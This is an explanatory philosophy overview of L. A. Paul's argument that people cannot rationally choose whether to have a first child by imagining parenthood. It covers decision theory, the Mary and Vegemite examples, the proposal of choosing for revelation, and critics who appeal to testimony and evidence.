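# L. A. Paul on choosing to have a child: the puzzle of transformative choice

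## The choice to have a child and the two ways it can change a person

The philosopher L. A. Paul is best known for the idea of a transformative experience, which teaches people something they could not have learned without living through it and also changes what they care about most. Going to war, emigrating and falling in love may all qualify. Paul's central example is having a first child. She argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have one by imagining what it would be like, which is how many people try to decide.

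*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) begins with an ordinary scene. A woman without children is now physically, financially and personally able to have one. She talks it over with her partner, imagines life with a child of her own and life without one, compares the two, and decides.

Most people would call this a sensible way to decide. Guides for prospective parents ask readers how they see themselves in five and ten years' time, whether they would be happy as a mother or father, and whether they want to stick to their current career plans. Paul's evidence for this norm is informal. She remarks in a footnote that a minute of searching online will turn up plenty of examples. This way of deciding is also fairly new. As Paul and Healy (2013) point out in *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting*, people used to have children to produce an heir, to get help around the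 house, or to avoid destitution in old age. The couple in the scenario are instead asking how good each life would be to live from the inside. Paul calls this subjective value, the value to a person of living through an outcome, which depends on what living through it is like. The term covers more than pleasure and pain, because what it is like to be a parent includes the beliefs, emotions and desires that come with being one. In the 2015 paper she calls it "phenomenal value".

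The argument circulated for some years before a journal printed it. Paul (2012) set out an early version in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, which she posted to an online archive that July. The short account by Paul and Healy followed in February 2013 with a link to the paper, and Lombrozo (2013) wrote about it for the American broadcaster NPR a couple of weeks later. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* extended the argument to other choices, such as whether a deaf person should get a cochlear implant. The journal *Res Philosophica* published the paper only in April 2015, so some responses to the "2015" paper date from 2013. Several replies appeared alongside it, including one by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), who remark on how much impact the article had had outside academia.

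### Expected utility, and two views of what it is for

Paul measures the couple's method against decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. A person using the theory lists the possible outcomes of each act and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it. They also give each outcome a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that it will happen if they do the act. They then multiply each utility by its credence, add up the products for each act to get its expected utility, and choose the act with the highest expected utility.

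Paul imagines a diner in the American Midwest choosing between a plain steak and an unusual seafood dish. As an illustration, suppose she values the dependable steak at 6, and the seafood at 10 if it is cooked well and 1 if it is chewy and fishy. She doubts the kitchen and puts her credence in a good result at 0.4. The seafood then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so she should order the steak. If a restaurant with Michelin stars offers the same menu and her credence rises to 0.8, the seafood's expected utility is 8.2, so she should order it instead. She should prefer the seafood whenever her credence is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

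Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, writes the rule in general form:

EU(A) = Σ p(A > S) × u(A ∧ S)

Here A is an act and S is a possible state of the world, such as "the kitchen cooks seafood well". p(A > S) is the person's credence that the world would be in state S if she did A, and u(A ∧ S) is the utility she would get from doing A in that state. The Σ means she adds up the products over all the states.

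Paul does not ask people to calculate this precisely, and her standard for ordinary people allows for approximation, ignorance and some mistaken beliefs. The diner could be quite vague about how much she would enjoy good seafood. If its utility lies anywhere between 8 and 12, the seafood still loses in the Midwest (between 3.8 and 5.4, against 6) and still wins in the starred restaurant (between 6.6 and 9.8). But even rough inputs need some reasonable basis. Paul mentions a man in an asylum who reasons flawlessly from mad beliefs to the conclusion that he should attack his fellow inmates. His calculations may be correct, but they use values that a person could not rationally hold, so his choice is not rational either.

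Decision theorists disagree about what these inputs are. On what Pettigrew calls the preference-first conception, the only mental states the theory needs are a person's preferences. Theorists who hold this view set conditions that rational preferences must meet. A standard condition is that anyone who prefers steak to seafood, and seafood to salad, must prefer steak to salad. They then prove that, for anyone who meets all the conditions, some set of credences and utilities ranks her options exactly as she does. The credences are unique, and so are the utilities apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit put different numbers on the same temperatures. But the numbers only represent her preferences. The diner cannot explain why she prefers the steak by citing the 6 and the 4.6, since on this view she has those utilities and credences only because she has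 that preference.

But people give reasons for their preferences, and they often have to work out what to prefer. Pettigrew's "deliberative conception" treats credences and utilities as real states of mind that a person can consult to make a choice or to justify it afterwards. Paul has this conception in mind. She notes in the paper that she takes utility to correspond to something psychologically real, such as the strength of a preference. She makes the same assumption in *The Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014), a talk from the same year as the book.

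Paul's challenge does not affect the preference-first conception. If a couple prefer having a child to not having one, and their other preferences are consistent with that, they have broken no rule. A theorist could work out their utilities afterward, but the couple didn't need to know them in order to choose. On the deliberative conception, they need at least a rough estimate of the value of life with their child before they can weight it by probability, and Paul claims that they cannot get one.

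From the start, Paul explicitly located the problem in the ordinary picture of how to make such decisions, a narrower claim than "decision theory fails for big choices". She also accepts that many decision theorists use the theory to evaluate choices, not to make them. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, objects that the deliberative picture is unrealistic because it has people consciously reasoning with credences and values to work out which act has the highest expected value. That objection seems fair for most people. Still, switching to the preference-first conception would not help the couple in the scenario much, because they don't yet have a settled preference and are talking in order to form one.

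### Mary and the Vegemite

The diner could assign her utilities because she had eaten steak, good seafood and bad seafood before. Paul then asks what happens when someone has no such experience, and borrows two examples from the philosophy of mind.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned every physical fact, including everything about light, eyes and brains. When she leaves the room and sees something red, Jackson thinks, as most readers do, that she learns what it is like to see red. He used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts. He reasoned that if Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn, there must be more to know than the physical facts.

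In *What Experience Teaches*, David Lewis (1988) held that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it, and involves no special kind of fact. But he agreed that lessons are no substitute for the experience. He had never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread popular in Australia, and he thought no description, however thorough, would let him know what it tastes like. Hearing that it is a bit like Marmite would not help unless he had tasted Marmite. In the postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, he allowed an exception for someone in whom the experience, or counterfeit traces of it, could somehow be produced artificially, so the barrier is practical, not logical.

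Jackson and Lewis disagree about what Mary gains when she leaves the room, but they agree that she could not have had it beforehand. Paul relies only on this point of agreement, so her argument does not depend on whether Mary gains a new fact, a new ability, or a new way of grasping an old fact. It therefore takes no side on physicalism, and rejecting Jackson's conclusion is no reason to reject Paul's.

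Jackson's Mary has a finished science of the brain and might be able to use it to predict which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul's one change to the story is to remove this science, because no prospective parent has anything like it. Paul's Mary cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Even if she somehow knew that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at seeing red is like.

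### Transformation of two kinds

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* when it teaches you what it is like and you could not have learned this without having it. Whether an experience counts depends on who has it. Tasting Vegemite might teach a lifelong Marmite eater very little, and seeing red teaches most adults nothing new. An experience is *personally transformative* when it changes your core preferences or what it is like to be you. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already written in 2006 about big decisions that change people in this way. Paul reserves the term *transformative experience* for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative.

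An experience can teach someone what something is like without changing who they are. Someone who tries Vegemite for the first time learns what it tastes like and then carries on with life as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says that seeing colour for the first time is "probably" another example. That caution seems right, because so little is known about how leaving her black-and-white room would change Mary.

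Pettigrew's version of the parenthood case, by contrast, involves only a change in core preferences. He imagines someone who is thinking about adopting a child and knows that, as a parent, he would value time with family more and time with friends less. Pettigrew deliberately leaves out anything the person cannot foresee. The difficulty is that the person knows what he will care about afterwards but does not care about it now. The case shows that better information would not remove every problem about choosing to become a parent, because someone could know exactly what was coming and still not know whether to decide by his present values or his later ones.

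Paul thinks that for most people a first child brings both kinds of change. The epistemic change comes from experiences new parents have never had, such as seeing and touching a newborn of their own, and the exhaustion and intense feelings that come with one. In the talk, Paul puts more weight on attachment. A parent bonds with one particular child, and much of the bond's character depends on what that child turns out to be like, so nobody can experience it before the child exists. As for personal change, parents often report that they have become less selfish or care about different things, and some think they have become different people. Paul's list of what might change includes how much a person cares about her career, whether she loves her partner more or less, and whether she will still love her cat as much.

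Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, says that people revise their values and preferences because they discover what the experience is like. The encyclopedia entry is more cautious and allows that the personal change might only accompany the epistemic one.

The qualification "most people" matters because Paul accepts that some parents keep their core preferences. She makes no such exception for epistemic change in the 2015 paper, where she holds that having a first child is always new in the relevant way. She concludes from this that people cannot tell in advance whether parenthood will leave them much the same.

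### What Paul leaves out

Paul means a *first* child, because someone who already has a child has a very similar experience to compare with having another. For simplicity, she also sets adoption aside, although she believes a version of the argument would cover it. Part of her case relies on the biology of pregnancy, birth, and hormonal changes in mothers and fathers. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, notices this but thinks the argument would work just as well without the biology, and Pettigrew's use of adoption suggests he agrees.

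Paul's argument also assumes that the person is morally permitted either to have a child or not to. Paul says only that she is abstracting from moral considerations, but Harman gives two cases that this excludes. In one, a woman knows that any child she conceived now would have a very short life, full of suffering and without joy. In the other, a woman looks after relatives who would go short of food if she had a baby. Either fact settles the choice, and the woman doesn't need to imagine motherhood first. As Bykvist notes, Paul concedes that people can choose rationally on moral grounds but sets such choices aside.

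Finally, the decision has to depend mainly on what parenthood will be like for the person choosing. Paul and Healy exempt anyone who wants a child solely to pass on some DNA, or who stays childless solely because there are too many people on Earth already. Such people can choose rationally, since they aren't relying on any guess about the experience. For people who also care about the experience, Paul allows that an outside reason can sometimes be strong enough to outweigh it whatever it turns out to be like, as when a tourist board pays visitors handsomely to try Vegemite. She doubts that many reasons for having a child are that strong. Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 5 to passing on her genes, while the experience of being a parent could be worth anything from −50 to 50 to her (illustrative numbers again). Her total could then be anything from −45 to 55, so her wish to pass on her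 genes does very little to help her decide.

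## Paul's case that imagining parenthood cannot guide a rational choice

Paul does not number the steps of her argument in the 2015 paper, but for someone choosing whether to have a first child, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. The chooser wants to decide mainly by how good each life would be for her to live, so the utility she gives each life has to reflect its subjective value.
2. Until she has a first child, she cannot know what having that child will be like for her.
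3. If she cannot know what it will be like, she cannot determine its subjective value, even approximately.
4. If she cannot determine the value even approximately, there is no utility she can rationally assign to it.
5. To choose rationally by this method, she needs at least an approximate utility for each of the two lives.
6. So she cannot rationally choose to have a child by this method, and she cannot rationally choose to remain childless by it either.

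Step 6 applies to remaining childless because comparing the two options requires knowing how good each would be. Someone who loves her career and her lazy weekends may know exactly how good her present life is, but she doesn't know whether it is better than her life with a child would be.

The words "even approximately" in step 3 make the argument much stronger than a complaint about rough estimates. The diner could choose well with only a vague idea of how much she would enjoy good seafood. Paul thinks a prospective parent lacks even that, because she cannot tell from anything she knows whether life with a child would be better or worse for her than life without one. Paul compares her to someone who must assign a utility to winning a lottery without knowing the prize.

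Mary, in her black-and-white room, might guess that seeing red will be frightening, and turn out to be right. Paul's answer is that Mary had no way of knowing this when she guessed, so it was not rational for her to rely on the guess. The same goes for a parent who expected to be happy and is. Paul thinks such a parent is rationalising if they say "I knew I would be one of the happy ones".

Steps 3 and 4 are open to question. People use evidence to make rational estimates of many things they don't know, such as tomorrow's temperature. Paul says in a footnote that Mary's belief about the value of seeing red cannot rest on evidence because she cannot know that value, but this doesn't follow. Paul also concedes that if a perfect physical duplicate of the chooser had a child and then told her what values to assign, she could use decision theory. Yet Paul doubts that even a duplicate could tell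 her what the experience is like. So someone could in principle learn the value of an experience without learning what it is like, and the argument depends on nobody having good enough evidence in real life. Critics who think other parents' testimony is good enough attack the argument at this point.

Some people want a child because they think parenthood would be the best life for them, and are deeply sad to learn that they cannot have one. Paul accepts that, on her view, this sadness is not a rational response, though she adds that it is neither wrong nor blameworthy. She expects some readers to find this conclusion offensive. It applies only to sadness that rests on a prediction about what parenthood would be like for them. People can also grieve simply because they wanted a child and cannot have one.

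### Rules for choosing under ignorance

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when someone cannot say how likely the outcomes are. Someone using the cautious rule, *maximin*, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, while someone using the optimistic rule, *maximax*, picks the act whose best outcome is best.

But maximin and maximax both need values for the outcomes. Suppose remaining childless would be worth between 20 and 60 to someone (invented numbers). If the worst outcome of becoming a parent is worth −100 to her, maximin favours remaining childless. If it is worth 30, maximin favours having the child. To use maximax, she needs to know whether the best outcome of becoming a parent is worth more than 60. Paul argues that she cannot supply these values for parenthood. Less demanding methods work with a range of utilities, but Paul thinks the chooser has no reasonable way to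 limit the range.

To get around this, Harman suggested to Paul that the description of an outcome could include its value. A tourist who has never tried Vegemite can list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as the two possibilities, and surely knows which is better. Paul replies that the tourist still doesn't know how intense the delight or disgust would be. That is a good reply if the tourist is calculating expected utility, which depends on how much better one outcome is than another. It is less convincing for maximin, which only requires ranking the worst outcomes. Many people would say with some confidence that the worst life as a parent is worse than the worst life without children. But then, according to maximin, none of them should have children, which makes it a poor rule for this choice whether or not Paul is right.

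### Can the experience outweigh everything else?

Paul thinks the subjective value of parenthood might *swamp* any other reason for or against having a child, including the wish to pass on one's genes. If the chooser cannot set a limit on how bad the experience might be, no other reason for having a child, however strong, guarantees that having one is the better option. Paul claims only that the chooser cannot rule out an extreme experience.

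Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, think other values can often decide the question, except for a rare kind of person they call a "texture fetishist". For such a person, an outcome's value depends very largely on "the texture of experiencing the outcome" (quoted in Villiger's 2024 survey, also titled *Transformative Experience*). Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, imagines giving this person a crystal ball that shows how happy and wealthy he will be as a parent, what will happen to his career, and how happy the child will be. He still cannot say whether he should become a parent, because he doesn't know exactly how it will feel. Bykvist thinks that few people are like this and that nobody is rationally required to be.

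Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, goes further, arguing that people should make big decisions mainly on other grounds. Achievement, close relationships and a meaningful life are good for people apart from how they feel, and Kauppinen thinks they usually matter more. The painter Gauguin could know that becoming a great artist was better for him than remaining a mediocre one, even though he could not have known what it would be like to leave his family for Tahiti. Similarly, a couple might have a child because they see it as the next stage of their relationship. Kauppinen adds that big decisions affect long-run happiness less than people expect, and that the exceptions are mostly predictable. For example, people can know that caring for a severely disabled child without any support would be hard, even if they have never done it.

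Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, defends Paul against both of Kauppinen's points. A couple who somehow knew that a child would make them miserable would probably not have one just to take their relationship to its next stage. Even if people eventually adapt, several bad years still count. Someone can also know that an outcome is bad without knowing whether its value is −1 or −100, and that difference greatly affects whether the risk is worth taking.

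Villiger also discusses an example from Reuter and Messerli, who tried to show that subjective value often makes no difference to the decision. A woman gives 40% of the weight in her decision to whether her partner wants a child, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood would be like. She scores each option from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Her partner wants a child, so having one scores 1 on that criterion and remaining childless scores 0. Their finances would be middling either way, so both options score 0.5 on money. On these two criteria alone, having a child scores 0.575 and remaining childless 0.175. Even if parenthood turns out as badly as it can and childlessness as well as it can, having a child still scores higher, by 0.575 to 0.425. When Reuter and Messerli asked people to weight the criteria for themselves, they gave subjective value only 17% on average.

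The arithmetic is right, but the scoring system rules out swamping because no experience can count for more than its 25%. As Villiger points out, the woman doesn't know how the worst life as a parent compares with having a disappointed partner, so she has no basis for setting the scale. The 17% is also a problem. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* argues that people tend to give more weight to things they can know about. They may care a lot about what parenthood would be like and still give it little weight because they cannot judge it.

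Villiger shows that a sufficiently terrible experience would outweigh the other goods, but not that such an experience is likely enough to worry about. Kauppinen need only assume that such outcomes are rare or easy to foresee. But Kauppinen admits that Paul's sceptical argument stands if a choice could have large, lasting and unpredictable effects on how someone feels. So the disagreement is largely about how often parenthood turns out very badly or very well, which the chooser cannot find out by introspection.

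### Following the numbers or following oneself

She could instead look at how things have gone for other people. Paul divides both parents and child-free people into the lucky, who are better off than they would have been in the other group, and the unlucky, who are worse off. If most parents are lucky and most child-free people are unlucky, it seems she could rationally choose to have a child without imagining what it would be like.

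Paul admits that the surveys available at the time are mixed, but thinks they suggest, if anything, that having a child lowers well-being. Her main objection to relying on them would hold whatever they found. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the statistics. In a second case, the statistics favor having a child, and Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable, has one because of them. Paul calls both choices bizarre. A third woman, Lisa, doesn't want a child and, because of the evidence, decides not to have one. Her choice looks normal, but Paul says it has nothing to do with her own feelings, which merely happen to agree with the evidence.

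Paul says the research isn't detailed enough to combine the two approaches, which would mean finding out which kinds of people become lucky parents and then checking whether one is that kind of person. She suspects that better research would be of limited help, because people would need to know things about themselves that they learn only by becoming parents. The chooser can therefore decide rationally, but only if she sets aside what she thinks parenthood would be like for her.

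Bykvist doubts that Sally's choice is bizarre. If she wanted a child because she expected it to make her happy, and she learns that it probably won't, then changing her mind is a sensible way to pursue what she already wanted. It would be odd if she had no view of her own and stayed childless because a social scientist told her to, but that would be letting someone else decide, which goes well beyond using evidence. This seems right about Sally as Paul describes her. Anne's case is harder to answer, because not wanting a child may be more than a prediction of unhappiness, and a person can reasonably hold to that preference despite evidence about how parents fare on average.

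Paul says that Sally and Anne give up authenticity, which means choosing from one's own first-person view of the outcomes without deferring to outside evidence. According to Villiger's survey, even if Sally somehow knew exactly how good parenthood would be for her, her choice would not meet Paul's standard unless she had reached that value by imagining the life herself. In her 2019 summary of the book, Paul gives a more practical reason for authenticity. People should take advice from doctors, scientists, friends and relatives but make the decision themselves, because they will raise the child and answer for the choice. This is a good reason for Sally to make up her own mind, but a weaker reason for thinking that she must do it by imagining, since she would be just as responsible for a decision that she based on evidence.

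Paul introduced an exception, "reflective replacement", in replies to critics published in 2015, which Villiger's survey describes. If someone can learn from science very accurately how good or bad an experience would be for them, they may use that finding in place of what they cannot imagine, and their choice can be both rational and authentic. For example, someone who has never taken heroin can refuse it on the evidence, although taking it would be transformative. This softens the 2015 paper, in which following the evidence always seemed to mean setting aside one's own point of view. The exception does not help the couple much, because the evidence about parenthood is much less clear.

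People can also refuse some experiences without any research, such as a shark attack or an amputation without anaesthetic. Philosophers call this the shark problem and disagree about why these cases are easy when parenthood is not. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* (2024) proposes that an experience makes rational choice difficult only if it could satisfy some of a person's new core preferences and frustrate others. On that account, parenthood is still hard, because a new parent may come to want both time with the child and a quiet life.

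### Revelation

In the book, Paul proposes that people can still choose rationally whether to have a child. They should ask whether they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they would become, whether it turns out well or badly, instead of asking how good life as a parent would be. Paul calls this choosing on the basis of revelation. Without predicting how good parenthood would be, someone who wants the discovery can rationally have a child, and someone who doesn't can rationally remain childless.

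Kauppinen objects that revelation is worth too little to decide the matter, and illustrates this with made-up numbers. Remaining childless is worth between 20 and 60, and the experience of being a parent is worth between −100 and 100. Discovering what parenthood is like is worth 10, but new parents lose the chance to discover what lifelong childlessness is like, which is worth 5. Revelation therefore adds 5 to the value of having a child and, by the same reasoning, subtracts 5 from the value of remaining childless, a difference of 10 in favour of having a child. Before counting revelation, having a child could be anything from 160 worse to 80 better than remaining childless. After counting it, the range is from 150 worse to 90 better, which barely helps the chooser decide.

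Paul could answer that a chooser who cannot know the value of the experience should ignore it, but not knowing how much is at stake is a poor reason to do so. Kauppinen compares ignoring it to choosing a restaurant for its food alone when one also cares about the price. The objection is especially awkward for Paul because it uses her own swamping argument. If the unknown experience might outweigh every other reason for having a child, it might outweigh curiosity too.

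It is also unclear what kind of value revelation has. Bykvist points out that if the value lies in how the discovery feels, nobody can know it in advance. Bykvist has tried both and reports that discovering the taste of Vegemite feels quite different from discovering what it is like to be a parent. Paul could reply that discoveries are similar enough for people to judge a new one by the old ones. But then people could judge parenthood the same way, from what they already know of sleepless nights, love and devotion to someone vulnerable, and they would not need revelation. If the value instead lies in having the knowledge, it is easy to understand, since people often want to know what something is like, and it becomes one more consideration to weigh against the others.

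Appealing to revelation also doesn't help someone rank two transformative options. A person choosing between having a child and emigrating to a very different country would discover a new life either way. Kauppinen suspects that the ordinary choice of whether to have a child has the same problem, since nobody knows at thirty what it is like to be childless at seventy. Paul tends to describe remaining childless as continuing a familiar life, but it also brings discoveries.

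Bykvist's other objection is about the child. Trying durian, a strong-smelling fruit, just to find out what it tastes like is sensible because nothing else is at stake. But having a child just to find out how parenthood feels sounds frivolous and self-absorbed. It creates another person, whose life may go well or badly, and a parent who acts on curiosity alone ignores that. Paul could say that she has set moral questions aside and is speaking only to people who are already free to choose either way. That answers the charge that revelation would permit wronging a child, but it doesn't make curiosity a good reason for having one, and most parents would probably be uncomfortable giving it as theirs.

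Paul has sometimes put the proposal more cautiously. Kauppinen reports that Paul told him in correspondence that she does not fully endorse the claim that revelation is enough to justify a major life choice. In the 2019 summary, Paul presents the proposal as "one way to respond" and says that *perhaps* what matters in many contexts is the discovery and what people make of it. She adds that life is much more of a gamble than people usually recognise. She does not withdraw either the original argument or the proposal.

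Revelation has few supporters, and the philosopher Agnes Callard is among those who reject it. Villiger and de Vries (2025), in *Breaking Up Rationally*, keep it, but only as the last of five steps for making transformative decisions. They would have people first consider whether moral reasons settle the matter, then whether past experience lets them roughly imagine the outcome, then what others report. The fourth step is to try to split the decision into smaller ones, as a couple can do by taking a break before they separate. The last, for use only if the others fail, is to ask whether they want to discover what the new experience is like. Villiger and de Vries intend the steps to apply to having children too, but the fourth is little use there because nobody can have a child for a trial period.

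## Critics who say the value of parenthood can be estimated in advance

Many of Paul's critics think that people can decide whether to have a child by relying on other parents' reports and what they already know about themselves. Some say that people can know a good deal about what parenthood is like before they have a child. Others accept that nobody can know this, but say that people can still estimate how good parenthood would be for them. Harman makes both the claim about knowledge and the claim about value. The claim about value could be true even if Paul is right about the limits of imagination.

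### Knowing what parenthood is like

Harman offers her own life as a counterexample. She has a sister seven years younger and has sometimes felt like a parent to her. Before Harman had a child, one of her closest friends had a baby, and Harman saw how the baby changed her friend's days. She also loved the baby in a way she had not loved any other baby as an adult. When she became a mother, she felt a new kind of joy, as she had expected, and loving her child felt much as she had imagined. Paul says it is impossible to know this in advance, so one person who did know is enough to refute her claim.

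Paul could answer that Harman had already had the relevant experience, and that a woman who half-raised a sister is like the Marmite eater who tries Vegemite. Paul could then keep the principle that nobody can know what an experience is like without having had it or something very close to it. But she would have to give up her claim that having a first child is always a new experience in the relevant way, and her argument would apply only to people who have had little to do with children.

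In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy argues that being a parent includes many experiences, such as caring for someone, meeting their needs, playing with them and being angry with them, and that most adults have had these experiences with somebody. Krishnamurthy compares such people to a version of Mary who grew up in a pink room. This Mary has never seen red, but if she enjoys pink, she has some reason to think she will enjoy red.

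Paul thinks that caring for other people's children is not similar enough to having one's own. Krishnamurthy replies that, by this standard, nobody knows what their next chocolate ice cream will be like, since they have never eaten one on this day in this mood. Paul can fairly answer that another ice cream is an experience of the same kind and a first child is not. But then she needs a way to tell when two experiences are of the same kind, and this is difficult because she accepts that a parent has a good comparison for a second child, even though much of what matters is the bond with a particular child the parent has not yet met. If loving one child can teach a parent enough about loving another, it is hard to see why helping to bring up a little sister should teach Harman nothing.

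Harman also points out that "you cannot know what it will be like" can mean two things. A woman cannot know whether she will have an easy pregnancy, a baby who sleeps or postpartum depression, but she may still know what each of these would be like. Someone who has been depressed before knows a lot about what postpartum depression would be like, and she can also find out whether she is at higher risk of it.

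### Knowing the value without knowing what it is like

Harman grants, for the sake of argument, Paul's claim that people without children cannot know what parenthood is like, just as Mary cannot know what colour is like before she sees it. Harman then imagines a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience, unlike anything they had anticipated, and they all seem to have lived more fulfilling lives since. Everyone who opened a second box reports a horrible experience and seems lastingly less happy. Harman knows nothing about what either experience is like, but she can rationally open the first box and leave the second shut.

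Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give a similar example. A funfair's Mystery Closet gives customers an experience they have almost certainly never had before. Mary is deciding whether to go in. She obviously should, because entry is free and thousands have gone in and all greatly valued the experience.

These cases refute the general principle that people cannot estimate the value of an experience unless they know what it is like. Paul seems to accept this. Dougherty and colleagues report that she agreed, in personal communication, that relying on testimony can be rational in cases like the Mystery Closet, but said that parenthood is different because people disagree so widely about how good it is.

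But disagreement doesn't always prevent a rational choice. Suppose Mary reads that half the people who eat durian quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating. She can assign each outcome a credence of 0.5, and whether she should try it then depends on her attitude to risk. The choice is harder with the vaguer information people actually get. Suppose instead that she reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting, a pen pal calls it the "king of fruits", and her prison guards tell her it is no big deal. Mary doesn't know how large the minority is or how much pleasure "king of fruits" implies.

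Besides listening to parents' testimony, people can watch how parents respond to having children. Anyone watching a dog race along a beach after a tennis ball can tell that it is having a good time, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also draw on their own reactions to similar things. Dougherty and colleagues describe a childless kindergarten teacher who loves being around children and seeing them develop, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks. He has some grounds for thinking he would value being a parent, even if he cannot learn from his pupils exactly what it is like.

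Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, grants that nobody can know the distinctive feel of parenthood in advance, and that this feel outweighs lost sleep, expense and everything else. He argues that a chooser therefore needs to know only whether the feel will be good or bad, which she can often predict from facts about parenthood and herself. For example, children of depressed parents are more likely to have emotional and behavioural disorders, and parents of such children report more stress and lower well-being, so someone who is depressed has some reason, though not a decisive one, to expect a worse time as a parent.

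Sharadin's method works only if the experience of parenthood outweighs everything else. Otherwise, a woman may know that parenthood would be good for her without knowing whether it would be better than a childless life that is also good. Paul claims only that the experience *might* outweigh everything else, so the chooser still needs some idea of how good or bad it would be. Sharadin also finds a modest use for imagination. If a woman feels happy or full of dread when she pictures herself with a child, the feeling may be a poor forecast, but it is evidence of her present attitude to parenthood, which will affect how she takes to it.

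### Is newness the problem?

Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's examples conflate two kinds of ignorance: not knowing what an experience is like, and not knowing which of several experiences one will have. A man looking at a grey sky may not know whether he will walk home wet or dry, although he knows what both are like. Conversely, if there is a single way it feels to be a bat hunting by echolocation, people know which experience the bat has but not what it is like.

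Paul says that seeing red might delight Mary or terrify her, so Mary is uncertain which experience she will have. Decision theory exists to deal with this kind of uncertainty. Dougherty and colleagues argue that the choice to become a parent is difficult because the evidence is sparse and messy. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody knows how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though seeing it would not be a transformative experience.

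Their conclusion that the newness of parenthood makes no difference seems too strong. Someone who has eaten durian several times doesn't need to reconcile the guidebook with the pen pal, because she can judge from memory which of them she agrees with. A first-time parent has no such memory, which is one reason conflicting reports are so hard for her to use. Lacking what would usually be her best evidence makes her estimate less reliable but not impossible, and Paul's argument requires it to be impossible.

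### Putting a number on it

Pettigrew shows how such an estimate could enter an expected utility calculation. His redescription strategy treats a person's ignorance of her own utilities as ordinary uncertainty about a fact. Pettigrew divides each possible state of the world further, according to which utility function the person turns out to have. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the utility functions she might have, the rule is:

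u(A ∧ S ∧ *my utility function is* uᵢ) = uᵢ(A ∧ S)

If a prospective parent has a certain utility function in a given state, the utility of an act in that state is the number the function assigns to the act. She can list the possible utility functions without knowing what parenthood is like, because utilities are just numbers. She then needs a credence in each possibility, and she can gather evidence about how likely each one is, as she would for any other fact.

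Pettigrew imagines a survey of a large random sample from a population to which the chooser belongs, in which 70% of respondents assigned a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. If she has no other evidence, she can reasonably have a credence of 0.7 that she would also assign it a high utility. Suppose, with utilities invented for illustration, that parenthood is worth 10 to people who value it and −6 to people who don't, and that remaining childless is worth 4 to her. Having a child then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−6) = 5.2, which is more than 4, so she should have one.

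If her credence that she would value parenthood is p, the expected utility of having a child is 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6. This equals 4 when p is 0.625. If her evidence is so messy that she can say only that p is between 0.5 and 0.8, the expected utility is between 2 and 6.8, and the calculation doesn't settle whether she should have a child.

The result also depends on how bad the bad outcome is. With p fixed at 0.7, remaining childless becomes the better choice once parenthood is worth less than −10 to the people who don't value it. At −20, having a child has an expected utility of only 1. She can't learn whether the low value is −6 or −20 from a survey that sorts answers into "high" and "low". Pettigrew's method allows her to spread her credence over both, but she still has to base those credences on something. He has therefore answered the charge that decision theory has no place for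 unknown utilities, but the practical question of how good her evidence is remains.

### Whose choice is it?

Paul objects that Pettigrew's method takes its credences from data about other people, so the resulting choice would not be authentic. Pettigrew replies that the woman would stop relying on the survey if she learned that everyone in it had drastically different utilities from hers about everything else. That makes sense if she is using other people to find out about herself, but not if she is simply deferring to the majority. Unlike someone who suppresses her own wishes to obey a moral code she doesn't share, she is trying to choose by her own values, though she is unsure what they will be.

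Dougherty and colleagues trace the worry to an ambiguity in "first-personal". Deliberation can be first-personal because the chooser imagines the experience from the inside, or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, and she can pursue that aim using other people's testimony. If Anne's reluctance was only a prediction about what would satisfy her, then on this view she has simply changed that prediction, and there is nothing bizarre about her.

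Paul can still say that the woman with the survey is missing something. Paul (2019) points out that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother doesn't tell her what being a mother will be like. Many people would like to be able to picture the life they are choosing, but being unable to picture it doesn't make the choice irrational or mean that it isn't their own.

### How good is the evidence from parents?

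Parents' love for their children makes their testimony harder to interpret. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, describes a fourteen-year-old girl who reasons that if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she did, so she should conceive now. This is clearly bad reasoning, although "I'll be glad I studied, so I should study" is fine. One sign of the problem is that the girl could argue just as well for waiting, since she would then be glad of the life she had instead.

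Harman explains the difference in a later paper. Loving a child makes it reasonable to prefer a world with that child in it, even if the parent's own life would have gone better without one. The student already cares about the exam, but the girl doesn't yet have a child to love. A woman who became a mother in her teens can therefore say without contradiction that she should not have done it and that she is glad she did.

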